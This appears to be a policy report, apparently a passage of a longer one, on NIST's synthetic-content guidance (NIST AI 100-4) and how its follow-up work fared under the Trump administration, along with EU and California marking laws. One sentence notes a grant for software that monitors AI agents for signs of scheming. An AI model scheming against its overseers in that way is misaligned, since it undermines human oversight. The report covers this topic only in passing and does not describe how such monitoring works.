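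The problems with C2PA make this finding more worrying. The Arizona election image was not deceptive, but it now fails validation because a certificate expired. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. That would avoid some false alarms, but people might distrust genuine pictures that have no label. Young and colleagues also worry that California's law could lead platforms to display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records.

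### Abuse imagery

NIST's chapter on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images covers safeguards at each stage. Developers can remove abusive images from training data, block prompts and outputs, and test whether their models can produce such material, though a successful test may itself be a crime. Filtering the training data is not enough, because a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine them. Platforms can share hashes of confirmed images to stop their spread. (NIST's text states that hashing "will prevent all harms", evidently missing a "not".) Watermarks and metadata might deter unsophisticated offenders and help investigators tell synthetic images from pictures of real abuse, but NIST found little evidence that they reduce harm. Many offenders use freely available models and can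 remove the safeguards, and a label does not undo the humiliation of the person shown. Offenders could also put false AI marks on photographs of real abuse, making investigators less likely to look for the child.

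## What happened to the report after January 2025

NIST published the final report on 20 November 2024, the same day the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The Network included government experts from nine countries and the European Union, with AISI as its first chair, and synthetic content was one of the meeting's three main topics. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. The report stayed online, but most of the work planned around it stopped or continued elsewhere. NIST still tests deepfake detectors, while other governments now lead work on watermarks, signed metadata and labels.

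### The research money

The month before the meeting, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) used its *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* to ask funders and scholars for help with research. It declared a "special but not exclusive interest" in the risks that NIST's report covered. Governments and foundations responded by pledging more than $11 million, as detailed in NIST's fact sheet for the meeting.

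| Funder | Pledge (US dollars) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million | One fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Not stated |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year | Four years |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year | Not stated |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Not stated |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 2025 |

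The pledges add up to $11.27 million if the Korean and Australian ones count for one year each. USAID's $3.8 million was a third of that and the only money from the US government. It was for a wider programme to help partner countries develop and use "safe and responsible AI", which could include research on synthetic content, so the amount meant for that research may have been well below $3.8 million from the start.

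The Trump administration began dismantling USAID in January 2025. On 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was cancelling 83% of its programmes because they did not serve, and sometimes harmed, "the core national interests of the United States". Documents that the administration later gave Congress put the share at 86%, with 5,341 programmes ended and 898 still active, according to Devex's *The USAID awards the Trump administration killed — and kept*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported that the cancelled AI projects included a famine early-warning system and a tool that detected tuberculosis from the sound of coughs. The State Department told Bloomberg Law that critical programmes remained active but did not say whether any involved AI.

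USAID formally closed on 1 July 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Farewell to USAID* (2025). There seems to be no public account of what happened to the $3.8 million. Given the scale of the cancellations, probably little of it reached research on synthetic content.

The other pledges did not depend on the US budget. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic content, as well as on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. It later awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to a detector for dangerous proteins and another to software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, so at most part of the money went to synthetic content.

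### The order ended but the report remained

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for AI law. It released federal officials from any duties under the order that they had not yet carried out, but did not cancel the documents they had already published. NIST can publish voluntary technical advice without an order from the president.

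Trump's next order on AI, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, could have affected the report directly. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything officials had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might be an obstacle to "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions they identified "as appropriate". The order names only two documents for revision, both OMB memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI (Federal Register, 2025).

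NIST still listed the report in its publications catalogue in July 2026, with the original date and no sign of withdrawal or revision, so it remains voluntary guidance. This is not surprising, because the report is a survey that requires nothing of companies, and the reviewers therefore had little to rescind.

### The four duties in section 4.5

The Department of Commerce seems to have carried out the first duty, to report to the White House on existing and possible methods. NIST said in *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a one-page summary dated 9 October, that it had "developed a memo" on the subject from the Secretary of Commerce to the White House. It did not say when the Secretary sent the memo, so it is unclear whether Commerce met the 26 June deadline. NIST added that it was finalising "a detailed report", evidently NIST AI 100-4.

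It is harder to tell whether Commerce fulfilled the second duty, to write guidance on tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content. NIST's web page about the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called NIST AI 100-4 its "first synthetic content guidance report". That suggests NIST meant the report to serve as at least part of the guidance, and the report came out a month before the latest possible deadline. But NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* had presented the April draft as work on the first duty, and the agency's list of its tasks under the order has no separate entry for guidance. The report probably began as background for the Secretary's memo and ended up as a first instalment of the guidance, with more to follow.

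Under the third duty, OMB had 180 days from the guidance to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. If the November report counted as the guidance, the deadline was 19 May 2025; if not, it was 21 June at the latest. Trump revoked the order well before either date, so OMB no longer had to issue anything. The fourth duty, which was for the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council to consider changing purchasing rules, had no deadline and also lapsed when he revoked the order.

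The timing mattered because the first two duties produced only documents, while the last two could have put the methods to use. A federal commitment to sign official content would also have given platforms and software makers a reason to support signed metadata.

### From AISI to CAISI

Guidance on AI-generated content was one of AISI's three "pillars" in March 2024, alongside testing and safety protocols, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024). In early March 2025, NIST sent a new research agreement to members of AISI's consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that helped with the institute's work. NIST removed the previous agreement's requests for help developing tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and for "labeling synthetic content". It added a priority, "reducing ideological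 bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". These details come from a WIRED story, republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change from AISI to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." That description does not fit NIST AI 100-4, which set no standard that could limit anyone.

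Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI does not include synthetic content. The centre was to test AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with foreign ones, and look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Lutnick also wanted it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a phrase broad enough to cover European rules on marking AI content.

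The administration's dislike of government work on misinformation probably contributed to the change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. Trump explained that "we are getting rid of woke". Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* objected that the recommendation "sounds like top-down censorship from the president". In May 2025, before the plan was finished, Biometric Update's *Deepfake threats reveal contradictions in Trump administration’s AI governance plan* had complained that it "celebrates technological ambition while sabotaging its foundations".

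Synthetic content had not returned to CAISI's agenda by 2026. In slides for an advisory committee that March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's main concerns as the adoption of AI, competition with China, and the security of American AI. In May, NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and announced six task groups, none of which covers watermarks, signed metadata or labels. One group studies misinformation, but as a fault in the language models that intelligence analysts might use. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

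### Deepfakes as evidence in court

Detection fared better in the Action Plan, whose goals include combating synthetic media in the legal system, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' summary, *White House releases AI Action Plan*. The White House recommended that NIST "consider developing" a project called Guardians of Forensic Evidence into a formal guideline for evaluating deepfakes, along with a voluntary benchmark for forensic tools. Guan, Horan and Zhang (2024), in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, had already presented the project at a NIST forensics conference while Biden was president.

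NIST said in its March slides that US forensic examiners had no standard guidelines for deepfakes and little trust in existing detectors, because too few benchmarks existed to test them. It planned to consult a working group of forensic specialists and experts from the Secret Service, then release a first "challenge kit" in September 2026.

*Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a NIST web page last updated in August, describes a kit for training examiners. The kit includes a sample collection of real and manipulated media, software for scoring a detector's output, and a guide to running a test and writing up the results for a court. NIST does not intend it as a final test of any product. As of that update, NIST also planned a public request for information on how examiners work but had not yet published it.

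The planned guidelines address several detector weaknesses that NIST reported in 2024. Examiners are to test a detector on newer kinds of deepfakes than those it was trained on, and on poor-quality material such as low-bitrate surveillance footage and files compressed by social media platforms. They should repeat the tests as new generators appear and after every software update.

The proposed scoring method is less convincing. NIST would rely on the ROC curve, which plots the share of fakes a detector catches at each false positive rate, and on the area under that curve (AUC). A judge who hears only the AUC will not know how often the detector flags genuine evidence, though the full curve would show it.

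NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs related tests in a programme called GenAI. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial of software that tries to recognise AI-generated images. Three of the plan's five authors, George Awad, Peter Fontana and Yooyoung Lee, had also co-written NIST AI 100-4, so they were still working on the subject after AISI left it.

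The programme's latest test is meant to be harder. According to NIST's *GenAI* page, the researchers start with realistic pictures of people who do not exist. They swap faces or bodies or change the setting, and also alter images in ways that fool detectors but still look real to people. NIST says the test is needed because detectors perform 45 to 50% worse in practical use than in academic tests.

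This work may help a court decide whether a disputed recording is genuine, but it will do little for someone who sees a picture online and has no forensic examiner to ask. NIST had considered provenance records better suited to the public, but the administration has kept the tools meant for specialists.

### The Network's agenda without the United States

At the San Francisco meeting, the Network had outlined a joint research agenda on synthetic content. Australia and Canada led the full version, which appeared on 14 July 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) lists nine supporters: Australia, Canada, France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The United States is the only founding member not listed. The agenda is not binding, and each member sets its own priorities.

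Much of it resembles NIST's report, including terms such as "digital content transparency" and "provenance data tracking" and the conclusion that no single technique can reliably protect people. It also repeats NIST's concerns about forged watermarks, privacy, and detectors that misjudge people writing in a second language. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is slightly more positive about watermarks. It cites researchers who think marking can be reliable against less sophisticated adversaries and reduce harm at scale, even if a determined expert can remove the mark.

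Several of the research questions concern practical use. The Network wants text watermarks that survive translation, which existing ones do not. It also wants a study of how C2PA, its rival SEAL and other specifications interact as files move between devices and platforms. It asks whether people could use labels to discredit genuine content, and calls for research on how these methods affect media outside the Global North, since most of the evidence comes from richer countries.

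### Marking becomes a legal duty

The European Union has gone beyond research and now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The requirement, in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It covers text as well as images, audio and video, which is why several companies began watermarking text this year. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

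NIST had declined to set a minimum standard for watermarks. The EU requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the limits of each type of content. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The European Commission also organised a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Under the first draft, released in December 2025, companies would combine several marking methods because none was sufficient alone. NIST's main finding was also that no single method was sufficient.

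California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and requires their providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects content made by their own systems. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's, and added duties that start later for large platforms and for makers of cameras and phones.

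The COPIED Act, a bill in Congress, would require NIST to develop standards for watermarks, provenance information and the detection of synthetic content. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025. If it passed, NIST's work on the subject would be required by statute, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

The original texts of the EU's AI Act, California's law and the COPIED Act are all older than NIST's final report, so none of them began as a response to it. The EU adopted its act in June 2024, and California's governor signed the state's law that September.
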